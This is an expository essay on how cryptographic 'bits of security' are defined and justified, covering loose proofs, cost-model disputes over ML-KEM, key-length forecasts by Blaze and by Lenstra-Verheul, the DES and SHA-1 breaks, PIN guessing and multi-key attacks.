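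A loose proof does not show that a system is weak, though the looseness can reflect a real attack. Koblitz and Menezes accept that someone may find a tighter proof, perhaps after a small change to the system or with a stronger assumption, and that there may be convincing informal reasons to think the loss is harmless. For some message authentication schemes, however, the proof loses a factor equal to the number of users, and an attacker willing to break into any one account can work faster by that factor. With 2^30 users, about a billion, this attack would reduce security from 128 bits to 98.

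Koblitz and Menezes also give a case where the less safe option has the tight proof. For one kind of elliptic-curve encryption, if all users share one curve, a tight proof relates breaking a chosen user's key to breaking anyone's key. No such proof is known if each user picks their own curve. They say it would defy common sense to conclude that sharing a curve is safer.

Galbraith offers a partial reply to Koblitz and Menezes, who had calculated that, because of a loose proof, a certain type of digital signature needs a group of about 2^354 elements to guarantee only 80 bits of security. The usual choice for 80 bits would be 2^160. Galbraith notes that they considered an attacker who is almost certain to succeed. For an attacker with T = 2^80 and ε = 2^-48, the pair behind a 128-bit key, the group needs about 2^296 elements on one way of counting and 2^384 on another. Relying on the proof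 may therefore require a smaller increase in group size than it first appeared, although both figures are still well above the 2^256 that designers commonly use for 128 bits. Other cryptographers have designed schemes whose proofs lose little or nothing as the number of users grows. This seems better where it is possible, since it removes the loss and nobody has to argue about what the loss means.

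### Attacks that exist but that nobody could find

The concrete definition has a flaw. It covers every program that runs within time T, whether or not anyone could ever write it. Bernstein and Lange presented strong evidence that such programs break AES with a 128-bit key, and three widely used public-key systems, with high probability in considerably less than 2^128 time. Taken literally, the standard claims of 128-bit security are false.

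Their simplest example is an attack that anyone can run. The attacker obtains the encryptions of 0 and 1 under the unknown key, feeds both into MD5, an old hash function, and answers with the first bit of the result. Across the 2^128 possible keys, this bit behaves like 2^128 coin tosses, so the number of ones will almost certainly differ from exactly half, typically by around 2^63. That gives the attacker an advantage of about 2^-65, far more than 2^-128, even though the attack exploits no weakness in AES. By the naive formula, log₂(T/a), AES would have little more than 65 bits of security. The Micciancio-Walter measure squares the advantage to 2^-130, so under that measure this attack does not bring AES below 128 bits.

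The attacker can increase his advantage by adding a fixed string to the input of MD5. Most strings hardly help, but a few produce a larger imbalance. Bernstein and Lange estimate that roughly one string in 10^3558 gives an advantage of 2^-58 or more. There are enough strings of about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes, for one this good to exist, and someone who had it could run the attack in well under a second. Finding it by trial would take vastly more work than testing every AES key. Bernstein and Lange's high-probability attacks also rely on information that would take more work to compute than an ordinary 2^128 attack.

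The standard definitions count the resources needed to run an attack but not those needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange are clear that AES users have nothing to worry about. But this omission undermines security guarantees derived from conjectures, because a theorem that assumes a false conjecture guarantees nothing.

Koblitz and Menezes describe a case where this led to a wrong number. In 2006 Bellare published a proof for NMAC, a way of computing message tags from a scrambling function such as MD5. The reduction used a pair of messages that exists but that nobody knows how to find, so its assumption about the scrambling function had to hold even against attacks that nobody knows how to find. Bellare checked the assumption only against the best attack that people could carry out, and concluded that NMAC with MD5 was secure for up to about 2^44 queries on messages of up to 2^20 blocks.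 When Koblitz and Menezes included the other attacks, the guarantee fell to at most 2^22 queries, about 4 million.

Many theorists still prefer to allow for unfindable attacks because they consider this more cautious. Koblitz and Menezes reply that allowing for them strengthens a proof's assumption as well as its conclusion, and that an assumption about attacks that cannot be found is hard to test. Bernstein and Lange regard the troublesome proofs as unusual and would repair the definitions instead. They recommend measuring an attack by the chip area it needs multiplied by its running time, and including the work needed to construct it. They expect most existing theorems to hold with different numbers after this change, but accept that some may have to be abandoned.

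## How is the number justified by what an attack costs?

Bits of security measure how much work an attack takes, but a designer still has to decide how much work is enough. The usual method is to estimate how much money the most dangerous likely attacker can spend, work out how many keys that money could try, and add bits to allow for computers improving while the secret must last. Cryptographers have published such calculations, with their assumptions, since the 1990s, so we can check them against what happened. The calculations agree fairly well on prices, but less on how expensive an attack must be before a designer can stop worrying about it. None of them can estimate the cost of an attack that nobody has invented yet.

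### From budgets to key lengths

In the mid-1990s, the US government generally limited exported mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys, and its own Data Encryption Standard (DES) had a 56-bit key. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, asked who could afford to find such keys by brute force.

The cost of searching for a key depended on the attacker's equipment. An ordinary computer cost nothing to someone who already had access to it, but it tested keys slowly. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its buyer can reconfigure for a particular task, cost about $200 and tested 30 million DES keys per second, roughly a thousand times as many as an ordinary computer. A custom chip cost $10 and tested 200 million keys per second, but only an organization willing to pay for the design and a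 large production run could get one. The table gives average search times at 1995 prices.

| Attacker | Budget and equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Key length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | spare computer time | 1 week | infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400, FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000, FPGAs | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
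| Big company | $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million, custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

Twice as many chips find a key in half the time, so a bigger budget speeds up the search without changing the price per key. Blaze and colleagues estimated that price at $38 for a DES key, whether the chips belonged to a corporate department or an intelligence agency, assuming custom chips that ran non-stop for three years.

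Each extra bit doubles the time and cost of recovering a key. Going from 56 bits to 75 multiplies them by 2^19, or about 524,000, so the agency's 12 seconds become about 70 days and the $38 becomes about $19 million. An agency with a $300 million machine could then recover only five keys a year, and Blaze and colleagues noted that its targets would have to be very valuable. They considered 75 bits enough for 1995.

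They also wanted data encrypted that year to stay secret for 20 years. Moore's law is the rule of thumb that the computing power available for a given cost doubles every 18 months, so an attacker would gain a factor of about 2^13 to 2^14 over those 20 years. Adding 14 bits to 75 gives 89, and they recommended at least 90.

### A key length for every year

Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this kind of estimate into a formula that gives a minimum key length for any year. They rejected a simpler rule, which required an attack to be a million times harder than the hardest one anyone had carried out. Their reasons were that the factor of a million is arbitrary, that unpublished attacks are probably years ahead of published ones, and that some users will always want a different margin.

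Instead, they asked users to name the year until which they would have trusted DES. Their own default was 1982, because the US government adopted DES in 1977 and planned to review it every five years. They assumed that DES was good enough for commercial data at least until the first review. Even so, a $50 million machine designed in 1980 would have found a DES key in two days, and they thought that some organizations could easily have afforded one. The starting point is therefore a level of risk that businesses had accepted.

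From 1982 onwards, the formula adds enough bits to cancel out the attacker's gains:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which is worth 12/18, or 2/3, of a bit per year.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years, which is worth 1/10 of a bit per year. Lenstra and Verheul took this rate from the US gross national product, which rose from $1,630 billion in 1975 to $7,269 billion in 1995, without adjusting for inflation.
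- Nobody finds a faster attack on the cipher than brute force.

If the new cipher runs as fast as DES, the minimum is

key length = 56 + (year - 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)

For 2026, this gives 56 + 44 × 23/30 = 89.7 bits. Lenstra and Verheul round up to whole bits in their table, which also lists the minimum cost of hardware for a one-day attack.

| Year | Formula | Their table | Minimum cost of a one-day attack |
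|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 56.0 | 56 | $40 million |
| 1996 | 66.7 | 67 | $105 million |
| 2013 | 79.8 | 80 | $341 million |
| 2026 | 89.7 | 90 | $841 million |
| 2050 | 108.1 | 109 | $4.4 billion |

The table ends in 2050. If the same trends continued, the formula would reach 128 bits around 2076, since 72 extra bits at 23/30 of a bit per year take about 94 years. The formula keeps the cost of an attack constant relative to attackers' budgets. The cost in the last column doubles every ten years, as budgets do, and the other 2/3 of a bit per year only offsets cheaper computing.

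Lenstra and Verheul acknowledged that the formula's assumptions are open to dispute. Some people expected Moore's law to fail around 2012, while others thought it too pessimistic for large machines. If computing per dollar had doubled only every 36 months since 1982, the formula would give about 75 bits for 2026. A user who had trusted DES until 1995 would need only 80 bits. These differences of 10 to 15 bits matter a good deal to someone choosing between 75 and 90 bits, but not to someone who will use 128 anyway.

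The two analyses are also close on prices. For 1996, Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 67 bits, at which a one-day attack would cost $105 million or more. The chip prices in Blaze and colleagues imply about $85 million for the same attack, but they wanted 75 bits at that time, which makes the attack 256 times more expensive. They wanted to hold off an intelligence agency for months, while Lenstra and Verheul wanted to match the protection that businesses had accepted from DES. The remaining difference is therefore mostly about whom to keep out, which more data on chip prices could not settle.

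### How a price limits a probability

The price of a full search also limits what an attacker can achieve with less money. Lenstra and Verheul note that searching a fraction x of the keys finds the right one with probability x. So for brute force, the attacker's chance of success, ε, is roughly his budget divided by the price of a full search. Breaking a 90-bit key in a day in 2026 would take $841 million worth of hardware, so an attacker with $841,000 worth has at most about a one in a thousand chance of success within that day. This is far above a philosopher's cutoff such as θ = 10^-12. With a 128-bit key, the chance falls by a factor of 2^38, or about 275 billion, to roughly 4 × 10^-15.

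Lenstra and Verheul accept the larger of these risks. They argue partly that a user who trusted DES had already accepted it, and partly that a partial attack doesn't pay on average, because a thousandth of the effort gives only a thousandth of the chance of success. They left the value of the data out of the formula, reasoning that the most any company can lose is the company itself, but pointed out that users can compare that value with the cost of an attack. The argument holds only if the attacker's prize is limited. It would not reassure someone who could lose a million times the cost of the attack.

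### The official levels

Government standards require considerably more than the formula does. In the United States, SP 800-57 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimates how many bits of security each algorithm provides at each key length. NIST's SP 800-131A specifies which algorithms and key lengths federal agencies may use.

*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft revision of SP 800-131A, gives the current federal minimum as 112 bits and discusses a planned move to 128. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, says the proposed date for the move is the end of 2030. The draft also explains how NIST withdraws an algorithm or key length. Agencies may still use one that is "deprecated", but the data's owner must judge the risk. Once it is "disallowed", they may no longer use it for the stated purpose.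 A "legacy use" label lets them decrypt old data or check old signatures, but by default their software should treat the results as no more trustworthy than unprotected data.

NIST's *Key Management* publication list still had the revisions of SP 800-131A and SP 800-57 as drafts in April 2026. According to NIST's *Key Management Guidelines*, last updated in December 2025, the final text of the new SP 800-131A was under internal review, which leaves the 2019 edition in force. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), the draft revision of SP 800-57, removed the time frames for approving algorithms and referred readers to SP 800-131A for them. Its comment period ended on 5 February 2026.

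Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has aimed for 120 bits since 2023 in its technical guideline TR-02102-1. By the Lenstra-Verheul formula, 112 bits would last until about 2055, 120 bits until about 2065 and 128 bits until about 2076. Brute force alone therefore cannot explain why NIST wants to move away from 112 bits around 2030. Barker and Roginsky write that NIST's guidance must also account for new attacks and for quantum computers, which would break most of today's public-key systems.

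### A yardstick from Bitcoin

Bitcoin mining gives a rough idea of how much computing people will buy when they can profit from it. Miners compete to find inputs whose hashes fall below a target, using custom chips that do nothing else. In 2025 their combined rate passed 10^21 hashes per second. A year at that rate is about 3 × 10^28 hashes, or just under 2^95.

| Amount of work | Time at 10^21 operations per second |
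|---|---|
| 2^80 | 20 minutes |
| 2^90 | 2 weeks |
| 2^112 | about 160,000 years |
| 2^128 | about 11 billion years |

Mining chips can't test encryption keys, so this only indicates scale. The exact rate hardly matters for the larger sizes, since a network ten times faster would gain only about 3.3 bits. But an industry of this size can now perform 2^80 operations in less than half an hour, and cryptographers have used that number as a prudent estimate of an attacker's total work.

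An attacker who could test 2^95 keys in a year would find a 128-bit key with probability 2^-33, or about 10^-10. That is a hundred times larger than θ = 10^-12, so an agent with that cutoff would have to take the possibility seriously. A cryptographer probably wouldn't, because the attacker would have to run the equivalent of a worldwide industry for a year to get a one in ten billion chance at a single key, though attacking many keys at once can improve the odds. The cryptographer also considers how much work the attacker must do to get that probability, and so can accept one above the philosopher's cutoff.

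### Why large margins are affordable

Designers can make keys much longer than the minimum because each extra bit doubles the attacker's search but adds very little computing for the defender. Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. In many applications, encryption is also a small part of the total computing, compared with tasks such as compressing sound or images. They saw no economic reason to vary the strength of encryption with the sensitivity of each message, and recommended using the strongest level that any message in the system might need.

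A margin like this also makes accurate forecasts less important. Suppose Lenstra and Verheul's recommendation of 90 bits for 2026 underestimated attackers by a factor of a million. The designer would need 20 more bits, or 110 in all, and a 128-bit key would still have 18 to spare. This is probably why so few people argue about the exact price of testing an AES key.

Adding a security margin takes more computation in public-key cryptography than in secret-key cryptography. The public-key system RSA depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Factoring methods are much faster than brute force, so RSA needs longer keys, and their length must grow faster too. For protection until 2040, Lenstra and Verheul recommend 101 bits for an ordinary secret key and 3,214 bits for RSA. That RSA key is about three times as long as the 1,024-bit keys that were popular when they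 wrote, which makes RSA between 9 and 27 times slower, depending on the operation. They expected faster processors to make up for the slowdown, though perhaps not on small devices such as smartcards. Elliptic-curve systems would slow down by a factor of four at most.

Extra key bits also don't fix weaknesses elsewhere in a system. In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or poor passwords rather than short keys. They describe network software that accepted 14-character passwords but encrypted the two halves of each one separately. If users choose from 62 letters and digits, a 14-character password has about 2^83 possible values. An attacker who can test each half separately needs at most about 2^43 tries, because the tries for the two halves add instead of multiplying.

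### DES: cheaper hardware

DES failed roughly as its critics had predicted. In 1977, the year DES was adopted, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a $20 million search machine and estimated that it would find a key in 12 hours. In 1980 Diffie revised the estimate to $50 million and two days. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would take 3.5 hours. Lenstra and Verheul report that after he presented it at a conference, somebody offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price.

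In 1997 volunteers on the Internet found a DES key in about four months, an effort that Lenstra and Verheul equate to about 3,500 PCs. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a $130,000 machine that took 112 hours on average to find a key.

This was about 24 times slower than Lenstra and Verheul would have expected. Extrapolating from the 1980 design, they put the time for a $130,000 machine in 1998 at 4.6 hours. They attribute the gap to the project's small scale, having been advised that each doubling of the budget would have quadrupled the machine's speed. If the machine had run for three years without a break, the hardware would have cost about $550 per key, compared with the $38 that Blaze and colleagues calculated for 1995. Both estimates erred on the safe side for defenders, because they made attacks look cheaper than they were for the first group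 to build a machine publicly.

Better mathematics played little part in breaking DES. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that, after many years of research, nobody had published a method substantially faster than trying all the keys. DES became breakable because computing in the 1990s was cheap enough to try every key, and several people had predicted this from the trend in computing prices before the first public break.

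### SHA-1: better mathematics

SHA-1 is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, here 160 bits long. People sign the fingerprint instead of the whole message, so an attacker who finds two messages with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. At this length, an attacker who hashes messages at random can expect a collision after about 2^80 tries. Lenstra and Verheul therefore treated SHA-1 like an 80-bit key and recommended it for use until 2013.

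In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to find collisions in the hash function SHA-1 in fewer than 2^69 steps, about 2,000 times faster than random search. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced the first actual collision after about 2^63 steps, using roughly 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-card time. They estimated that someone renting machines at low prices could repeat the main part of the work for about $110,000. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a more dangerous collision, in which the attacker can choose how each message begins. They paid about $75,000 to rent 900 graphics cards for two months, and estimated that a simple collision would cost only $11,000.

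The formula forecast only the price of a random search, so the timing of the first collision, four years after the recommendation expired, does not show that the formula worked. The 2017 attack took fewer steps than a random search by a factor of 2^17, or about 131,000. Without the improved method, a collision would have cost about $14 billion at 2017 prices. According to the formula, 63 bits stopped being enough in 1991, four years before SHA-1 was published.

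Cheaper hardware mattered too. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, the price of computing would have fallen by a factor of about 26,000 between 1995 and 2017. At that rate, the 2017 attack would have cost almost $3 billion in 1995. Hardware and mathematics therefore contributed similar amounts, about 15 bits and 17 bits respectively. The designers of SHA-1 could predict the hardware gains from the existing trend, but that trend didn't account for the mathematical gains.

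Other systems have failed in the same way. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, traces the history of 22 cryptographic systems or assumptions and records ten breaks, at ages from 6 to 22 years. All ten, including the breaks of SHA-1 and the more recent scheme SIDH, came from new attacks rather than from a change in the price of known ones. The sample is small and Gupta and Rana chose it themselves, so the break rate is a poor forecast. The pattern is still useful because the budget calculation tracks only the price of known attacks.

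New mathematics can also make attacks easier much faster than better hardware does. Gupta and Rana calculate that improvements in lattice sieving, the main method for attacking one family of newer public-key systems, reduced the estimated work for one attack by 78 bits between 2008 and 2016. That is almost 10 bits per year, compared with 2/3 of a bit per year from cheaper computing. There was no further improvement over the next nine years, and they warn against extrapolating from the earlier rate.

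Lenstra and Verheul assumed that mathematical progress against RSA would halve the computation needed for an attack every 18 months, in line with the previous 25 years. For ordinary ciphers and hash functions they assumed no such progress, because they expected users to replace any design that turned out to be weak. That is reasonable for new data, but replacing a design doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later. A generous margin would cover a loss like SHA-1's 17 bits, since a 128-bit system would still have 111. But no practical margin would have been enough for the knapsack systems of the 1980s, which Lenstra and Verheul say were "suddenly wiped out" by a new type of attack.

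### What should the attacker pay for memory?

Cryptographers do not always agree on the cost of even known attacks. In the talk *Attacks Cost Models*, NIST researcher Perlner (2022) explained that a single number of bits would ideally measure a system's security. To calculate that number, analysts often have to assume the relative costs of memory, data transfer, hardware, energy and time, and how an operation on a quantum computer compares with one on an ordinary computer.

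A search for an AES key uses almost no memory, so these assumptions barely change its estimated difficulty. They matter a lot for Kyber, because the best known attacks on it use lattice sieving, which stores and compares an enormous number of vectors. Kyber lets two parties agree on a secret key and is meant to resist quantum computers. NIST standardized it as ML-KEM, in three sizes: 512, 768 and 1024. The smallest is supposed to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, and the middle one at least as hard as AES with a 192-bit key.

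*GAUGE* shows how much depends on the price of memory. Gupta and Rana multiply an attack's running time T by its memory M raised to some power c:

cost = T × M^c

If c is 0, memory adds nothing to the attack's cost. If c is 1, every unit of memory counts toward the cost for as long as the attack runs. For ML-KEM-768, T is 2^186 and M is about 2^132, so the cost in bits is 186 + 132c.

| System | Memory free (c = 0) | Memory at full price (c = 1) | AES target | c needed to reach the target |
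|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 118 bits | 202 bits | 128 bits | 0.12 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 186 bits | 318 bits | 192 bits | 0.045 |

If memory is ignored (c = 0), both systems fall short of their targets, ML-KEM-768 by 6 bits. If memory is fully counted (c = 1), ML-KEM-768 exceeds its target by 126 bits. It meets its target at a c of about 0.045, which Gupta and Rana describe as counting memory at 4.5% of the unit of time. That description makes the change sound smaller than it is, because c is an exponent. When an attack needs 2^132 units of memory, a c of 0.045 multiplies its cost by about 64. Their abstract also gives the 4-5% figure for ML-KEM-512, but the calculations in the body give 12%.

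Another weakness of the comparison is that its two columns may count different things. The free-memory figures for ML-KEM come from a simplified model that critics of Kyber also read as counting the iterations of an attack, while the AES figures count keys tried. An iteration and a key trial may take different numbers of elementary operations, so a gap of 6 or 10 bits between the columns may not mean much. For AES-128, NIST estimates an attack at about 2^143 elementary logic operations, or about 2^15 for each key.

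*Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, a message about the planned standard on a public mailing list, called Kyber-512 "a very close call" when attacks are counted in those units, and said it might be a few bits weaker than AES-128. It argued that the real attack would cost more because of its memory use. How much more depends on the pattern in which the attack reads and writes data, and the message acknowledged that this is not easy to calculate.

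Estimates of the resources such an attack needs have changed. Cryptographer John Schanck published an estimate that it would have to move bits between neighbouring racks of equipment 2^152 times. Other cryptanalysts pointed out an error, and the corrected figure was 2^142, about a thousand times lower. In the mailing-list thread *Structure of memory access in sieving*, Schanck replied that his post was about how limits on memory access increase the resources an attack needs, and that it did not suggest Kyber-512 was weaker than AES-128.

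In another thread, *Kyber security level?*, a critic compared two estimates of the operations needed to attack Kyber-512 with the 2^143 for AES-128. One estimate was 2^151 and the other, which counts memory access, was 2^154, so the margin was only 8 to 11 bits. The critic thought the analyses were complicated and poorly tested and could be wrong in either direction, and wanted NIST to withdraw its claims that the three versions of Kyber match AES. In contrast, a review of ML-KEM by PQShield (2026), a company that develops post-quantum cryptography, found that all three versions meet or exceed their target levels under cost models it regards as conservative.

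The critic seems right that the evidence does not support a confident claim about Kyber-512's security to within a few bits, because a correction of 10 bits to one estimate is about as large as the margin in dispute. But nobody in these exchanges described a practical attack, and an error of 10 bits would still leave Kyber-512 far beyond the reach of any machine anyone could build today.

Gupta and Rana say that NIST counts memory in its comparisons, while the German BSI and its French counterpart do not. They conclude more generally that if one system is stronger than another under one weighting of the attacker's resources and weaker under a different weighting, any single ranking has to favour one of the two. They prove a version of this for a broad class of ratings, though they say the underlying mathematical fact is old. A figure such as "128 bits" is therefore incomplete without the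 weight given to each of the attacker's resources, just as a probability of success is incomplete without the number of guesses.

A designer can mostly avoid the argument by choosing a larger margin. The mailing-list message that called Kyber-512 a close call also recommended the middle size, now ML-KEM-768, as the default. If memory is not counted, ML-KEM-768 may fall 6 bits short of AES-192, but its 186 bits still exceed a 128-bit target by 58.

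## How many tries does the attacker get?

A single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a random four-digit bank PIN and a 2^-128 chance of matching a random 128-bit key. Both figures can be good enough because the number of guesses differs. A thief gets three before the bank blocks the card, while someone who has intercepted an encrypted message can keep guessing keys for as long as he can pay for the machines. To judge a bound on one try, a designer has to know how many tries there will be, how many targets each one can hit, and whether anyone can stop the attacker.

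### Offline and online attacks

In an offline attack, the attacker already has something to check guesses against, such as an intercepted message. He searches unseen on his own machines, and only his resources limit how many tries he gets. The budgets and key lengths given by Blaze and colleagues and by Lenstra and Verheul all concern offline attacks. In an online attack, every try must pass through the defender, who can count tries, slow them down or refuse them.

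A thief with a stolen bank card is an online attacker. With three different guesses at a random four-digit PIN, he succeeds with probability 3 in 10,000. If the card has a daily withdrawal limit of £300, his expected gain on the first day is about 9 pence. A bank can accept that probability of success, though no cipher designer would.

However, the three-try limit applies to each card, and nothing limits how many cards thieves can try. If they try three PINs on each of a million stolen cards, they can expect to open about 300 accounts. The bank is almost certain to lose money, even though each customer is still fairly safe.

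The figure of 3 in 10,000 also assumes that every PIN is equally likely. Bonneau (2012), in *Customer-chosen banking PINs*, presents 204,508 four-digit codes that people chose for a phone app. The three most common (1234, 0000 and 2580) account for 18,883 of these, so a thief who tried them would guess correctly about 9% of the time, about 300 times as often as if the codes were random. People may choose bank PINs more carefully than phone codes, but probably not carefully enough to bring the thief's chance down to 3 in 10,000.

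Bank-assigned PINs can be unevenly distributed too. *Probability Theory for Pickpockets* analyzes the method German banks used to calculate PINs from 1981 to 1997. Some digits came up more often than others, and a thief who knew the method and could read the magnetic stripe had about a 1 in 150 chance of guessing a PIN in three tries. If the PINs had been evenly distributed and never started with zero, the chance would have been 1 in 3,000. A bound on the success probability of one try therefore has to hold for the attacker's best guess, not for a typical one.

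The limit on tries must also hold against insiders. A corrupt programmer with access to the system that checks PINs could write a program that tries every PIN for one account. It would need about 5,000 guesses on average, which a computer can easily make. The attack works even though the PIN is as long as before, because the defender no longer controls the number of tries.

### Two parameters for two kinds of attack

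Some systems face both kinds of attack, and their designers set a separate number for each. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing those inputs to each other. Danish sugar beet farmers, for example, used it to hold an auction without revealing their bids to the country's only sugar beet processor.

*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes two security parameters. The computational security parameter, κ, governs attacks that improve with the attacker's offline computation, such as breaking the encryption. Designers typically set it to 128 or 256. The statistical security parameter, σ, governs attacks that offline computation does not make easier, and is typically 40 or 80. For instance, an attacker might be able to cheat if his message correctly predicts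 a random value that an honest party will choose in the next round. A faster computer won't help him predict a value that hasn't been chosen yet, and he may get only one guess.

The chance that someone violates the system's security is then at most

2^-σ + ν(κ)

where ν is a negligible function that depends on the attacker's resources. Suppose that σ is 40 and κ is 128, and that the attacker can test 2^80 keys, which gives him a 2^-48 chance of finding the right one. The total is 2^-40 + 2^-48, only 0.4% more than 2^-40. Raising κ to 256 would remove almost all of the second term and barely change the sum. If the attacker has unlimited computing power, κ is no use at all, and Evans and colleagues require ν to be zero.

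A value of 40 is far too small for κ, as it is for a key, but it can be reasonable for σ because each try needs the victim's participation. If the parties run the computation once a second and the attacker gets one guess per run, the attacker will succeed about once every 35,000 years on average. But a busy service that runs it a million times a second would fail about once every 13 days, so its designer has a good reason to choose 80 for σ.

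The two numbers are harder to combine when one system contains parts of both kinds. In 2022 Li, Micciancio and others proposed a standard called (c,s)-security, under which every attack must either require too much computation or be too unlikely to succeed. Specifically, every attack must face at least c bits of computational security or at least s bits of statistical security, which depends only on the attack's advantage and not on its running time. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu give s = 80 as more than acceptable in practice, and c of 128 or higher.

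A system can meet this standard without reaching either level by itself. Suppose that only two attacks on it are known:

- A cheap attack takes 2^20 steps and has an advantage of 2^-90. Dividing the steps by the advantage gives 2^110, so the system falls short of 128 bits of computational security.
- An expensive attack takes 2^130 steps and almost always works. The system therefore has practically no statistical security, because an attacker with unlimited time would win.

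The attack that needs little computation is too unlikely to matter and the other needs too much computation, so the system passes with c = 128 and s = 80. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu argue that this is acceptable wherever people would accept each level separately. They also proved that cryptographers can still use a standard proof method, in which they replace parts of a system one at a time and add up the small losses, so the combined standard is workable in practice.

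### A budget for small probabilities

The union bound applies to all these cases. If each of N tries succeeds with probability at most p, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most N × p. This is why a negligible probability per try stays negligible over polynomially many tries. With actual numbers, a designer can divide the largest acceptable total probability by N to get the limit for each try.

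For example, suppose that the operator of a service wants a chance of at most 2^-40 that anyone ever breaks into any account. The service has 2^20 users, about a million, and an attacker can make 2^30 tries against each, about a billion. That makes 2^50 tries in all:

2^-40 / (2^20 × 2^30) = 2^-90

Each try must have a success probability of at most 2^-90, or about 8 × 10^-28. If the operator had applied the 2^-40 limit to each try instead, the attacker could expect about 2^10, or 1,024, successes. Both designs have "a failure probability of 2^-40", so the phrase is ambiguous unless the operator specifies whether it covers one try, one user or the whole service.

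The bound is close to exact when the tries are independent and the total is small. Here the true chance would be lower than 2^-40 by only about 2^-81. If the tries tend to succeed together, the bound overstates the attacker's chance of success, which is safer for a designer than understating it. The bound can also exceed 1. For the million stolen cards it is 300, which is useless as a probability but is still the number of accounts the thieves can expect to open.

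The sum is a sound count of successes only if one success doesn't make the next one easier. In November 2015 Bernstein described a mistake of this kind in a draft standard for UMAC, a method of computing message tags. The draft gave a forging probability of 1/2^60 and stated that an attacker who tried 2^60 tags would probably get one right. Bernstein said the attacker would probably get at least 2^58 right, because a few lucky forgeries reveal enough secret information to forge messages at will. The union bound limits the chance of the first success, but after that the bound on each try no longer applies. Bernstein wanted the probability of any forgery to be so small that attackers have no hope of achieving the first one.

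### Attacking many keys at once

An attacker has to guess separately for each stolen card, but an offline attacker can sometimes test one guess against everybody at once. Suppose many people encrypt the same known block of data with AES, each under their own 128-bit key. The attacker collects and sorts the results, then encrypts the block under a guessed key and looks for a match in the list. The guess matches any particular user with probability 2^-128, so with 2^48 users on the list, it matches at least one of them with probability about 2^-80.

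After 2^80 guesses, the attacker can expect to find one key. The same work against a single chosen user would succeed with probability 2^-48. Each owner on the list faces that same risk, which is below a cutoff of θ = 10^-12, although one of them will probably lose a key. Bernstein points to a technique that nearly eliminates the overhead of moving data when the attacker checks every guess against such a long list.

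An attacker who makes T guesses against N keys of k bits has a chance of about T × N / 2^k of finding at least one key, as long as that number is well below 1. Loup, in *128 Bits of Security and 128 Bits of Security*, uses Bernstein's example of a machine with 2^32 circuits that each make 2^64 guesses. The machine has a 2^-32 chance of finding one particular 128-bit key and a 2^-22 chance, about one in 4 million, of finding at least one of 2^10 keys. Loup observes that many national lotteries offer worse odds.

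With elliptic-curve keys, by contrast, other people's keys do not help the attacker find a first key. He can already make as many targets as he wants from a single key by adding random numbers of his own to it, and any of the resulting related keys will reveal the original. Bernstein compares two systems that both count as having 80 bits of security by the average number of keys found among 2^20.

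| Steps | 80-bit cipher keys found | 160-bit elliptic-curve keys found |
|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | 2^-10 | 2^-60 |
| 2^60 | 1 | 2^-40 |
| 2^70 | 2^10 | 2^-20 |
| 2^80 | 2^20 (all of them) | 1 |

On these grounds he accused NIST of inconsistency. NIST had ruled out 160-bit elliptic curves after 2010 because an attacker could break one key with 2^80 work, but it still recommended AES-128, where the same work breaks one key in a batch of 2^48. His arithmetic is right, but a batch of 2^48 is about 35,000 keys for every person alive. That number is less absurd than it sounds, because software makes new keys for each connection, but the attacker would also need all the keys to have encrypted the same known data.

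A longer key is the simplest defence. Bernstein's rule is that an attacker using all available resources should have at most a one in a billion chance of success, or about 2^-30. For 2^80 guesses and 2^48 targets, meeting that rule takes a key of 80 + 48 + 30 = 158 bits. With 256-bit keys, the attacker's chance of finding even one of the 2^48 keys would be 2^-128.

Another defence is to stop users from encrypting the same data in the same way. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) considers systems in which each key comes with its own secret random offset, which changes the input to the cipher. The attacker can then no longer compare one trial encryption with every user's. Suppose there are 2^22 keys of 128 bits and the attacker makes 2^70 guesses. His chance against one key is 2^-58, and multiplying by the number of keys gives 2^-36. With the secret offsets,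 the corresponding term in the paper's bound for AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, is of the order of 2^-50. Multiplying by the number of targets never understates the attacker's chance, but a closer study of the system can show that having many targets helps him much less.

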